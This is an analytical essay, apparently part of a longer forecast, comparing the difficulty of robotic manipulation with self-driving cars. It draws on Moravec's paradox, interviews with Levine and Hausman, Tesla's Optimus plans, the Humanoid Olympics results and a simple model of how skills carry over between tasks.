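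This makes it hard for a robot to learn by trial and error. A common method is to add small random changes to its movements and keep the ones that work better. *Into My Arms* explains that in open space every change gives the robot some useful information, but in a tight space the same changes mostly cause collisions. Practice on real robots is also slow and can be unsafe, and somebody usually has to put the objects back after each attempt. A robot learning to crack eggs needs a new egg each time, whereas a car can repeat a left turn by driving round the block.

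Even so, the number of joints is a poor measure of difficulty. According to *Into My Arms*, learned controllers have achieved superhuman performance in drone racing, parkour by four-legged robots and even turning objects in a hand without seeing them. A person can also demonstrate a task by teleoperation, so the robot doesn't have to search through most of the bad movements. And the hard part of driving was predicting what other people would do, not choosing a steering angle. Comparing outputs provides good evidence that acting is harder for a robot with hands than for a car, but it doesn't show how much longer the whole problem will take to solve.

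### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recounted that computer programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems by 1965. When researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the results shocked them. Programs that only reasoned were about as good as first-year university students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Two decades later, Moravec's university had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only a "complex and unreliable machine"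 to move the pieces.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in absolute terms people aren't very good at it. We don't notice how hard seeing and moving are because every healthy person can do both. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

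The paradox fits the recent history of AI well. Newman observes that virtually all of the visible progress has been in work done inside a computer, and that there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT for the public to try. The paradox's implications for driving are less clear, since drivers also have to see and move. If older skills are harder to automate, manual skills should take longer to automate than driving, which people have done for little more than a century on roads built to make it easy. But the age of a skill is an unreliable guide. Vision is extremely old, yet computer vision has improved enormously in the past decade or two.

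Sceptics rely heavily on Moravec, although he was an optimist about robots. In 1991 he expected a first generation of "universal robots" between about 2000 and 2010, which would do jobs such as cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals. A second generation would learn from experience by 2020, and machines able to replace people in every essential task would follow around the middle of the century. He estimated that the first generation would need a computer that could perform a billion operations per second. Ordinary phones passed that level years ago, but no such robot is on sale. Moravec (1998) admitted that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 still didn't exist, but wrote "this time for sure!" about his newer predictions.

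So even Moravec underestimated how much his paradox would delay robots. This strengthens the sceptics' case a little, although his mistake could also have a more ordinary cause. He assumed that robots mainly lacked computing power, but they also needed better learning methods and much more data. He also noticed in 1991 that fashionable approaches to robotics kept producing simple demonstrations before they stalled on real problems. One of his examples was neural networks, which now control almost all of the leading robots.

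Driverless cars had already finished a desert race when Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara (2007) warned that such successes made a rapid spread of robots into daily life seem likely, but that many of the promising uses would be impossible without advances in manipulation. They were right about the order, since robotaxis are now a real business while robots that handle ordinary household objects are still experimental.

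### Two views from inside robotics

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, quoted in Understanding AI, write that learning for robotic manipulation now "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars". They say there has been "a real breakthrough", and robots can now fold shirts, which seemed basically impossible five years ago. The self-driving cars of 2015 were a real breakthrough too, but developers still had most of the difficult work ahead of them.

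Their comparison is about how far the field has come, whereas Plappert's is about how hard the problem is. Someone could accept theirs and still think that robots will take no longer than cars did. Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public five years after 2015, and had about 4,000 cars after 11 years. If manipulation followed the same path from 2026, robots would offer a similarly limited service in 2031 and work in the thousands, in a dozen or so cities, by 2037. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the comparison doesn't by itself imply a wait of many decades. The argument for a longer wait needs Plappert's stronger claim that robots are a harder problem than cars.

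Hans Peter Brondmo reached his view after running one of the most expensive attempts to build a general-purpose robot. He joined Google X, Alphabet's laboratory for ambitious projects, in January 2016, when it had to decide what to do with what was left of nine robot companies that Google had bought (OODA Loop's *Inside Google's 7-Year Mission to Give AI a Robot Body* reproduces the opening of his account). This led to Everyday Robots, which aimed to build robots that could learn to help with "just about anything" (X's *Everyday Robots*). After seven years, its one-armed robots on wheels were tidying researchers' desks and sorting rubbish.

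The team disagreed about how to teach them. According to Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024), some researchers wanted to combine learning with hand-written instructions, which they thought would give the best short-term results. Others, including Google's co-founder Larry Page, preferred end-to-end learning, in which the robot receives a general task and works out how to do it, but this proved unachievable. Brondmo came to believe that "many, many thousands, maybe even millions of robots" would have to work in the real world before end-to-end learning could produce more than fairly narrow skills. Most of the humanoids installed so far do no work from which a robot could learn a job.

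Brondmo's experience deserves weight because he had more money, time and talented staff than many robot start-ups. But it is becoming dated. Alphabet shut the project in early 2023, before the current robot foundation models, and moved some of the team into its AI laboratories. Google DeepMind has since released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid's whole body, including its fingers, and adapt to a different robot in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. By DeepMind's own figures, the robots are still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. Brondmo was clearly right that this work needs patience, but robots may need fewer examples than he thought.

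### What the containment argument proves

Carolina Parada, the head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told WIRED in an interview quoted by Slashdot that the company's goal is "physical AGI", which means getting "a robot to do anything that a human can". Humans can drive, so a robot that met this standard could drive too, as Brooks argued about human-level AI. Full automation of labour, in which machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, also can't come before level 5 driving. It would include driving ambulances, snowploughs and delivery vans, which people do in almost every condition that a human driver can manage, and a machine that could do these jobs would be capable of level 5 driving.

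This containment argument is sound if it is about what machines can do. A government might ban driverless cars, or a humanoid might learn to drive ordinary cars before any company sold a level 5 vehicle, and neither would affect the conclusion. But the argument shows only that full automation can't come before level 5 driving, not how long after it will come. If machines first manage level 5 driving in 2040, full automation could follow in the same year or a century later. The same reasoning applies to any other job, because full automation requires machines that can do all of them. The argument is useful to a forecaster only if level 5 driving comes late, so someone who believes Musk's promise of software that works everywhere in 2027 learns almost nothing from it.

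Some sceptics think that level 5 driving requires something close to general intelligence. The long tail includes scenes that a driver can handle only by understanding what people are doing, such as the delivery truck that blocked Brooks's street. Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would take a machine with general human-level intelligence. If driving is AI-complete, it will probably take a long time to automate, but general labour should follow sooner afterwards. A machine intelligent enough to drive everywhere would also be intelligent enough for most other work, and the remaining obstacles would be its body and its training. It is therefore hard to argue both that level 5 driving needs general intelligence and that it is a narrow skill that reveals little about other jobs.

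The containment argument also doesn't apply to a useful humanoid. A robot that moves crates doesn't need to drive, so it could become profitable long before level 5 cars exist. Even a general-purpose humanoid might come first, because its ordinary tasks might not include driving.

To conclude that full automation will come decades after level 5 driving, a forecaster needs at least these further premises:

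1. Some necessary jobs are much harder for machines than driving in all conditions. Plappert's contrasts and the problem of contact support this premise, but they don't measure the difference.
2. Robot developers won't close most of this difference while others are still working on level 5 driving. The longer level 5 takes, the more time they have.
3. Learning some tasks won't make the remaining ones much quicker to learn, and no general advance in AI will solve driving and most other work at about the same time.
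4. Hands, motors and the supply of training data will improve slowly, even if companies spend far more on them and AI systems do much of the engineering.
5. Rare failures will keep machines worse than people in at least some jobs for decades, even after machines have dealt with the rare failures in driving.

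## The case that humanoid workers are close

People who think humanoid workers are close argue that robot companies can start selling earlier and learn faster than self-driving car companies did, and that they can use much better AI. They rarely claim that manual work is easier than driving, but they think these advantages mean a harder problem might still take less time.

Most of them have money at stake. Musk says Optimus will eventually provide 80% of Tesla's value (Axios, September 2025). Fortune (2026) partly credits his vision of humanoids and driverless cars for the recovery in Tesla's share price that year. Brett Adcock runs the humanoid company Figure, and Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips and simulation software to robot makers. The researchers Sergey Levine and Karol Hausman co-founded Physical Intelligence, a start-up developing foundation models that should in principle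 control any robot. These people also know the technology very well, and some of the best objections to their arguments come from their own interviews.

### How Levine compares robots with cars

In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (September 2025), Patel asked Levine whether robots, like self-driving cars, would need another ten years after their first good demonstration. Google had started working on self-driving cars in 2009, and Patel remembered watching demonstrations as a teenager, but the cars were only now in service.

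Levine first argued that perception has improved. In 2009, engineers could build a system that saw well enough for a demonstration, but they would "hit a brick wall" when they tried to make it work more widely. Perception software now copes far better with new scenes. He said this was "just an argument for 2025 being a better year than 2009" and didn't make robotics easier than driving, and that manipulation is in some ways "a much, much harder problem".

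Levine thought it was easier to get started with manipulation than with driving. No sensible parent would let a teenager learn to drive alone, but many would let a child wash the dishes unsupervised, even though dishes can break. A robot that corrects its own mistake finishes the task and also learns how to avoid the mistake next time. Drivers have fewer chances to learn this way, because their mistakes can have serious consequences. Levine accepted that some manual tasks are dangerous too. For those he relied on common sense, meaning reasonable guesses about events the robot has never experienced. For example, a model trained on text and images can guess what happens to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign, which no self-driving car could do in 2009.

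Levine therefore cares less about when robots will be finished than about when a "flywheel" will start, in which robots do useful work, the work produces data, the data improves the robots, and the better robots get more work. He hoped this would begin within a year or two, and his median estimate for a robot that can run a household was five years. Patel suggested such a robot could also do most blue-collar work. Levine wouldn't say what share of physical labour robots could do by then. He compared them to coding assistants, which have taken on bigger tasks each year and mostly made programmers more productive. He argues that useful robots will gradually become general, but he doesn't forecast full automation.

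Levine's argument isn't specifically about humanoids. He expects engineers to build robots in many shapes for different jobs, rather than "mechanical people". Huang has defended the human shape, arguing that people built the world for their own bodies and that recordings of people are more useful for training a robot that moves like them. Brooks, in a passage reproduced by New Savanna (2026), says he is optimistic about robots in the fairly near term, but rejects the idea that a humanoid form will "magically" make them useful. If Levine and Brooks are right, robots could take over a lot of manual work even if few of them are humanoids.

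### Mistakes that people can put right

In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Hausman said that a robot can be useful in many tasks with 95% reliability, and that a household wouldn't mind if it folded every hundredth item badly. (One bad item in a hundred is 99% reliability, a considerably higher standard.) A car that failed catastrophically that often would be unusable. On Tesla's second-quarter call with investors (Tesla, 2026), Musk said that if a Tesla robotaxi injured even one person, it would be headline news worldwide and regulators would "immediately clamp down". A badly folded shirt has no such effect, so a laundry robot can start work while it still makes mistakes that a car company would have to eliminate first.

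An early start is valuable if the robot learns from its work. Physical Intelligence first trains its model on examples from teleoperation, then lets the robot try the task itself. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct the robot. The model uses these marks to learn to estimate, at each moment, how likely the robot is to succeed. Further training encourages movements that raise the estimate and discourages those that lower it.

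Hausman's colleague Tobi Springenberg gave some examples. A robot making espresso pressed the coffee grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. People corrected it in 30 to 50 attempts, and after training on those attempts it became much gentler. Another robot, which was folding boxes for chocolates, began to pick up two sheets of cardboard at once when a badly perforated shipment arrived. Engineers would probably not have thought to simulate this problem, but the robot ran into it while working, and the same training method taught it to separate the sheets and put one back.

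The podcast's host asked whether learning to press coffee had made the robot better at folding boxes. Springenberg said it hadn't, although the company could use the same procedure to fix each fault. He hoped that as the models grew, learning one movement would help more with similar ones. He added that many uses have "a really, really long tail of things that can go wrong". Learning on the job is therefore good evidence that a useful humanoid is close, because such a robot only has to master its own job. It would bring a general-purpose humanoid closer only if lessons from one job helped with others, or if companies could afford to repeat the process thousands of times.

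Mistakes also have minor consequences in only some jobs. According to Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, Applied Intuition, which makes software for driverless trucks and other machines, thinks robots and autonomous vehicles need to be much more reliable than chatbots or coding tools. The Hindustan Times notes that a robot strong enough for hard physical work is probably strong enough to hurt a person nearby. Even a simple breakdown can be a nuisance. Musk said that if an Optimus fails, its owner has to carry a 70-kilogram robot out "like a body".

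Understanding AI accepts that a humanoid's mistakes may be less likely to kill someone than a car's, but expects humanoids to face many of the same obstacles to deployment. Hausman himself would for now avoid jobs where failure could be catastrophic, and perhaps homes too, because of safety and privacy. The argument from lower risk is strong for laundry and cardboard boxes, but it gives little reason to expect robot electricians or carers sooner.

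### Stopping to ask for help

A robot folding clothes can stop for a minute and wait for advice without endangering anyone, whereas a car in traffic has to keep driving until it finds somewhere safe to stop. A stopped car can still block a street, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

Robots are also becoming easier to teach. Levine told Patel that once his company's model was good enough, staff no longer had to steer a robot's arms for every lesson. They could stand beside it and tell it to pick up the cup, then put it in the sink, and the model could learn from these instructions. He expects robots and people to work together at first, partly because the people will want the job to succeed and so will have a reason to give useful help.

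But the robot has to detect when it needs help. Physical Intelligence's success estimates are encouraging. When a robot was about to put a coffee holder into the machine at the wrong angle, the estimate fell 30 to 40 steps before the failure. Springenberg said 50 steps last a second or two, so the warning came only about a second ahead. That is long enough for a robot to pause, but not for a person to step in. Pausing isn't always safe. Most legged humanoids have to keep balancing and will fall if their motors stop. A robot lifting a patient or holding a pan of hot oil can't safely freeze while it waits for help.

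A robot that asks for help also needs a person to answer. If each robot needs help once every ten minutes and each answer takes one minute, one person can help at most ten robots, and fewer if several ask at once. If those ten robots work at half a person's speed, they do the work of five people with one helper. That might be a good business. It could also make a general-purpose humanoid practical before it was fully independent, since a family could answer some of its questions. Full automation of labour, however, would require robots to work without human help.

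### Earning money from one job first

A humanoid maker can sell a robot that moves crates even if it can't open a jar, whereas Waymo's software had to handle almost everything on its chosen streets before the company could carry a passenger without a driver. Adcock's original plan for Figure put factories, warehouses and shops ahead of homes, so that the company would earn money in fairly predictable places while it worked on harder ones.

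A robot may not need to work by itself to earn money. The Hindustan Times points out that some companies already pay workers in low-wage countries to watch over small fleets of partly autonomous delivery vehicles. A humanoid company could do the same. This partly answers Plappert's objection that a robot without autonomy has few buyers, because a remote worker might be cheaper than a local one and might supervise several robots. Hausman argues that when customers pay for work that also produces training data, the cost of collecting the data is "basically negative". Physical Intelligence had expected to need about five years to put a robot into commercial use, but he said it did so in 2025, less than two years after it started.

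Hausman also warns that robotics start-ups often begin with a grand vision of a general machine, then choose one application. They cut corners and add special solutions for it, and soon they do nothing but pick items in warehouses. Physical Intelligence has put off choosing a product partly to avoid this. His warning weakens the idea that a series of paying jobs will naturally lead to a general-purpose humanoid, because a company that takes the quickest route to success in the first job may learn little that helps with the second.

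Humanoids also have to compete with conventional machines. According to Understanding AI, companies have already automated most of the single tasks that economically justify a great effort. The more varied work that remains can probably support some useful humanoids, but it is much less clear whether there is enough of it to pay for developing a general one.

### A better start than Google had in 2009

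Hausman explains why he thinks this attempt is different by describing the earlier ones. Engineers first tried to write rules for every situation a robot might face, but the world was too complicated. They then trained separate programs to see, plan and control the robot, which worked better, but the connections between the programs kept failing. Next they trained a single network to turn camera images directly into movements. It needed a huge amount of data and lacked common sense because it was trained only on robots' experience.

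Current robot foundation models start with a vision-language model trained on text and images from the internet. Levine's company has used Gemma, which Google lets anyone download. Developers add a part that produces movements and train the combination on data from robots. A robot asked to clean a kitchen can therefore recognise a sponge and work out that the dishes go in the sink, even if its training data did not include that kitchen. In January 2026, Huang announced that the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics had arrived.

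General AI models may be able to help even without this extra training. OpenAI's Astra wasn't designed for the physical world, but when connected to a robotic arm and a camera, it taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the Hindustan Times reports. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, argues that once robots can reliably perform short, dexterous actions, existing AI will be able to chain them into complicated tasks. He expects that in less than two years, a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

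Better AI also reduces the demands on the robot's body. Factory robots traditionally had to be precise because they repeated the same motion without checking the result. A robot that watches its own hand can correct small errors, so it can use cheaper parts. Levine worked with a $400,000 research robot in 2014, later bought arms for $30,000 each, and now uses arms that cost about $3,000. Hausman adds that people cleaned whole houses by teleoperating robots more than a decade ago, which suggests that a lack of intelligence limited robots more than their bodies did.

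This is a good but incomplete reply to Plappert's point about immature hardware. Teleoperation shows that a robot's body can do a task, but not that it can keep doing it for years. The fault in Agility's circuit board appeared only after thousands of steps.

Relying on general AI models for the planning also has problems. Understanding AI doubts that developers can cleanly separate planning from movement, because people often change their plans based on what they learn while working. Someone who finds a rusted bolt while repairing an engine may have to change the order of the whole job. The internet also contains very little information about how a hand should move. Springenberg says his company now trains its model mostly on data from robots.

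Patel pointed out that Google, Meta and others had been training robots with similar neural networks for years and had kept hitting obstacles. Levine replied that those were research projects, and that a working robot model needs an industrial effort "more like the Apollo program". He may be right, but he also has an interest in saying so, because his company is raising money for such an effort.

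A more serious problem is that self-driving companies have access to the new models too. If common sense from the internet were enough to deal with rare situations, it should also have helped cars to reach level 5, and nobody has a level 5 car yet. This isn't decisive, because cars have to meet a stricter safety standard, but it suggests that rare situations are still hard even though foundation models have made them easier. Apart from automated research, the head start is still the best argument here for expecting a general-purpose humanoid, since it's the only one that directly addresses places and tasks the robot hasn't seen.

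### From Tesla's cars to Optimus

Tesla claims a further advantage from its work on driving. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, told investors that Optimus uses "the same end-to-end strategy" as the company's cars. The team that developed the driving software now also works on Optimus. Elluswamy expects people to give Optimus a task the way a driver types in an address and lets the car drive there. In a shareholder update reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026), Tesla also says that its training computers are "feeding both vehicle & humanoid autonomy".

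Other companies make similar claims about the method. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* introduces Wayve, a British company that bet early on training one network to drive, and describes its approach as now reshaping robotics too. Outside developers have adapted open models from Hausman's company to driving, farming and surgical robots, and Hausman says one kind of model can somehow make sense of all this data. He therefore thinks general robotics may not be "that much harder" than driving, and might even be easier, though he admits the answer is still unknown. Adapting a model to many fields is also much less demanding than making it reliable in any of them.

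Musk gave the most direct reply to Tesla's claim on a call in October 2026, when he said that, for Optimus, Tesla doesn't have "this vast fleet of cars from which we can gather training data" (Teslarati, *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*). Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in its "Optimus Academy" and to record its factory workers. It can reuse its methods, chips and engineers, but has to collect most of the data about physical work from scratch. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), a Chinese account of the same call, adds that the robot's AI architecture still needs work and that its hands remain the hardest part of the hardware.

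Even moving the software from one car to another takes some effort. Musk told investors in the summer that before Tesla could put many Cybercabs on the road, it had to collect new driving data using versions fitted with a steering wheel and pedals. A humanoid, with its legs and fingers, will require much more new data than the Cybercab, which drives on the same streets and follows the same rules as Tesla's other cars.

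Tesla's driving software also hasn't reached level 5, so a method that works "just like" it may produce an impressive robot that still needs supervision. Musk says that no existing humanoid can do generalised tasks, and that Optimus will be the first. He has an obvious interest in dismissing his competitors, but his claim about existing humanoids includes Optimus, so Tesla hasn't yet shown that the transfer works. For now, Tesla's experience is better evidence that it can train and manufacture a useful humanoid than that a general-purpose one is near.

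### What Plappert concedes

Plappert accepts that robots have advantages over early self-driving cars, but he thinks these are outweighed by immature hardware, disorderly workplaces, a large number of tasks, few early buyers and little free data.

Whether Plappert is right depends largely on what kind of humanoid a company wants to build. If it only needs a useful one, it can choose an orderly warehouse, a single task and a customer who will pay for it. Most of the five disadvantages Plappert describes then shrink, although the robot still has to last and the company still has to collect data. The robot also gains most in this kind of job from human help and from mistakes that cost little. Many of the optimists' arguments are about jobs like this, such as moving crates. Plappert's view is more convincing for a general-purpose humanoid, which faces all five disadvantages and will make some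 expensive mistakes.

### If AI takes over the research

All of these arguments assume that people will do most of the research. Another group of forecasters expects AI systems to take over, in which case past progress in either driving or robotics would be a poor guide. The best-known version is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, examine the physical side in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Neither group sells robots. Put together, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

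1. AI systems learn to write the code and run the experiments for AI research, so better AI systems arrive sooner.
2. Companies run huge numbers of these systems and set many of them to work on robotics. They invent better training methods and simulations, and design better hands and motors.
3. Developers install the new software on existing robots, which become more capable without any new parts.
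4. AI systems also direct human workers, who can build and test new machines without having an expert's knowledge themselves.
5. Robots gradually take over this physical work, including the work of making more robots.

The fourth step matters because it means that AI systems can affect the physical world before good robots exist. People already have excellent hands and can build what an AI system specifies. Levine makes a point similar to the fifth step. He told Patel that computers and phones don't help to assemble more computers and phones, but robots can help to make more robots because that is physical work.

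This is the only argument here that clearly supports full automation of labour, because it gives a reason to expect the last and hardest jobs to follow quickly. The others explain only how robots might get started. It challenges the premises that robot bodies and training data will improve slowly and that no general advance in AI will solve driving and most other work at about the same time. Level 5 driving would still have to come before full automation, but the gap between them could be short.

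The main objection is that much of robotics research involves waiting for physical things to happen. Suppose a new robot hand would take six years of design, programming and analysis at the present pace, plus four years of physical testing. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the project would still take 4.6 years. Even if that work took no time, the tests would take four years. The start-up Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to the Hindustan Times. A machine that bends a wire once a second would need about 230 days to check this. A faster machine would finish sooner, as long as the extra speed didn't change how the wire wears out. Understanding AI similarly says that the problems of making legged robots safe "don't necessarily benefit from quicker AI progress".

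Simulation can replace some of the tests, but Levine doubts it can replace experience. He says simulated practice lets a robot rehearse and consider alternatives, but doesn't teach it anything new about the world. In the case of the sticky cardboard, an AI system could have thought about folding boxes for a very long time without guessing that the next shipment would be badly perforated.

Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic develops AI models, accepts this kind of limit in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, but says the speed of the outside world and the need for data, among other things, would hold back even a very intelligent system.

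Another reason for caution is Brooks's estimate, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. Much of that time goes into false starts. But the estimate reflects the pace of human researchers, so it can't refute a claim about how fast research would go without them. AI systems might recognise false starts sooner, or test a thousand designs at once where a university laboratory tests one. They would help least with tests that must run for a long time, such as checking whether a robot hand still works after three years in a greasy kitchen.

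## Does the variety of tasks multiply the difficulty?

Anyone who expects robots to take over general labour decades after level 5 driving has to assume that learning some manual tasks won't make the rest much quicker to learn. Thousands of tasks will take far more work than driving did if each needs its own training, but if skills carry over between tasks, the thousandth might need almost no extra training. People tend to assume that skills carry over because a person who can do one difficult thing can usually do many easier ones. Brooks told Scientific American that watching a robot do one thing well "fools us into thinking" that it has a human's general competence.

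### Adding up the effort

Suppose a team needs 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, to teach a robot its first manual task. If each of 1,000 tasks takes just as long, the total is 1,000 working years. Now suppose that each task takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, because the robot reuses what it has learned. If q is the share of the effort that remains from one task to the next (0.99 for a saving of 1%), the total for N tasks, measured in first tasks, is

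(1 − qᴺ) / (1 − q)

This total never exceeds 1 / (1 − q), however many tasks there are. If each task takes 1% less time than the one before, 1,000 tasks take about 100 working years, and the last one takes about five minutes.

To compare this with driving, suppose that automating driving took 20 times as much effort as automating the first task. The figure of 20 is invented, but automating towel folding is surely a much smaller project than automating taxi driving.

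| Saving on each new task | Effort for 1,000 tasks, in first tasks | Effort for the thousandth task | Total compared with driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Same as the first | 50 times as much |
| 0.1% | 632 | 37% of the first | 32 times as much |
| 1% | 100 | 0.004% of the first | 5 times as much |
| 10% | 10 | Practically nothing | Half as much |

Two people can agree on how hard driving was to automate and how many tasks there are, and still differ by a factor of 100 on how hard general labour is to automate.

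The model underestimates the difficulty of automation in two ways. First, even a robot that learned instantly would need someone to install it and check its work. If that takes a day for each task, 1,000 tasks take at least 1,000 days of work, although many teams can share the work. Second, companies start with easy tasks. If later tasks are harder, the extra difficulty could cancel out much of the saving.

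### Whole jobs

Employers mostly hire people for jobs, which are bundles of tasks. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, and a robot has a 90% chance of being able to do each one, independently of the others. Its chance of being able to do all 20 is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. For a 90% chance at the whole job, it would need about 99.5% on each task. (These are chances that the robot has the skill at all, not how often it succeeds when it tries.)

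The chances aren't independent. A robot uses the same hands and software for every task, so one that can wring out a cloth and wipe a sink can probably wipe a bath too. If the 20 tasks overlapped completely, the chance of doing them all would be 90%. But a robot would also average 90% if it always succeeded at 18 tasks and always failed at the other two, and then it could never do the whole job. Hardware often causes failures like this. One of Physical Intelligence's robots has a gripper too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so more practice at other laundry won't help it turn the sleeve the right way out.

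An employer can also divide the job so that a person does the tasks the robot can't, and one person might do this for several robots. Even if the chances were independent, the robot would have about a 68% chance of managing at least 18 of the 20 tasks. Waymo did something similar when it left snowy roads out of its operating domain. Dividing the work this way would be enough to make a humanoid useful, but not to fully automate labour.

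### The Humanoid Olympics

The best-known test of varied manual skill is *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, published in September 2025 by Benjie Holson, a roboticist who had worked at Google X and has since moved to OpenAI. Holson set 15 household tasks and filmed himself doing them. At the time, most successful robots learned by imitating hundreds of teleoperated examples of an action lasting 10 to 30 seconds. This worked well for folding laundry, and Holson chose tasks that he thought would require something new. The robot had to do each task by itself, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as he did.

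The ticks mark the tasks that Physical Intelligence completed.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door with a lever | Self-closing pull door with a lever ✓ |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt ✓ | Turn a sock inside out ✓ | Hang up a dress shirt and fasten a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels ✓ | Make a peanut butter sandwich ✓ | Open a lock with a key from a keyring ✓ |
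| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag ✓ | Peel an orange by hand |
| Wet work | Wipe a worktop with a wet sponge ✓ | Clean peanut butter off its own hand ✓ | Wash a greasy pan ✓ |

Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or 18 months. Physical Intelligence announced its results after about three and a half months. Understanding AI counts ten successes, while Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* counts 11, probably because it includes the orange, which the robot peeled with a metal tool, against the rules. Counting the key task as a success is also generous. The robot picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had wanted to drop the keyring into its hand, and he still lists that version as unclaimed. Other teams took two of the bronze medals. IHMC Robotics got a robot through the first door in 18 seconds,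 and Sunday Robotics rolled the socks. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but the results changed his mind and he now says at least six.

The robots were still much worse than people. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that they had an average success rate of 52% and got 72% of the way through a task on average. They took four to ten times as long as a human on almost all the tasks, according to Understanding AI. Staff also had to collect new examples for each task. The 176 successful examples for the sock task amounted to about eight hours of data, and most tasks needed less than nine hours.

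Physical Intelligence also gave the same lessons to an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier practice on robots. This model failed at every task and got only 9% of the way on average. The comparison matters for the effort model because the earlier practice had been on other tasks, so skills clearly do carry over. Even so, the robot with earlier practice needed hours of teaching for each new task and then failed about half the time.

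Teaching a robot to do one task in more settings can also take much more data. Holson told Scientific American that these skills might not work with a different table, different lighting and a different sock, and that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data. At that rate, eight hours of sock-turning data would become 80 and then 800. Some of the teaching now takes less data. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange without tools and turned a sock inside out after 32% fewer examples than Physical Intelligence had needed.

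In January 2026 Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, published 15 harder tasks:

- Eggs: catch a thrown egg, fry one and slide it onto a plate, and separate a yolk using the shell.
- Tools: clean up a large ketchup spill, hammer in a nail, and wind and throw a yo-yo.
- Bedroom: make a bed, put on a fitted sheet, and put a duvet into its cover.
- Fingertips: open a granola bar, turn to page 67 of a paperback held in the hand, and sort a hand of playing cards.
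- Whole body: carry a coffee table through a door with a person, take out the rubbish, and get into a car and buckle up.

Most adults can do nearly all of these, but the tasks demand abilities that the first set didn't test. A robot has to move quickly to catch an egg, for example, whereas it can turn a sock slowly. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of the new tasks. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) also reports that humanoids struggled to hammer nails, though they broke records in sprinting. The lack of announced solutions to Holson's second set is only weak evidence that the tasks are hard, because companies may have preferred other demonstrations. But it does suggest that the quick success with the first set didn't make the second easy.

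### New rooms, new objects and new tasks

Companies use "generalisation" to mean several different things. A robot might fold a familiar towel in an unfamiliar kitchen (a new background), fold an unfamiliar kind of garment (a new object), or use an air fryer for the first time (a new task). Handling new tasks matters most for the effort model.

Robots have become much better at coping with new backgrounds. Pete Florence, who runs Generalist, a start-up that builds robot foundation models, told Understanding AI that changing the background is basically "solved", at least for his company. At a trade show in March 2026, Generalist's robot took a phone out of its box and put it back without any training in the hall. Roboticists were impressed because a change of lighting used to ruin many demonstrations. Florence was less sure about new objects. A robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into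 a backpack with a zip may not manage one with buckles.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results on new tasks, from a Physical Intelligence model of the same name. On tasks in its training data, the model often succeeded more than 90% of the time. On new tasks, or known tasks with a robot that had never done them, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. The new tasks it could do when simply asked were short, such as wiping a pair of headphones, spinning a desk fan or scooping rice into a cooker.

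The robot failed at longer new tasks unless a person talked it through them. To cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, for example, it had to be told to pick up the potato, then to open the air fryer, and so on. The team then trained a separate planning model on these spoken instructions, without anyone having to steer the robot's arms. With that model, the robot could do the task alone about as well as it had with a person's guidance. If this works widely, people will be able to teach robots some tasks in a few conversations.

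The same model also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, succeeding in 80% of attempts, although all its examples of folding laundry came from other, mostly lighter robots. Ten experienced teleoperators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, managed 80.6%. With this kind of transfer, a company wouldn't have to start again each time it changed its hardware.

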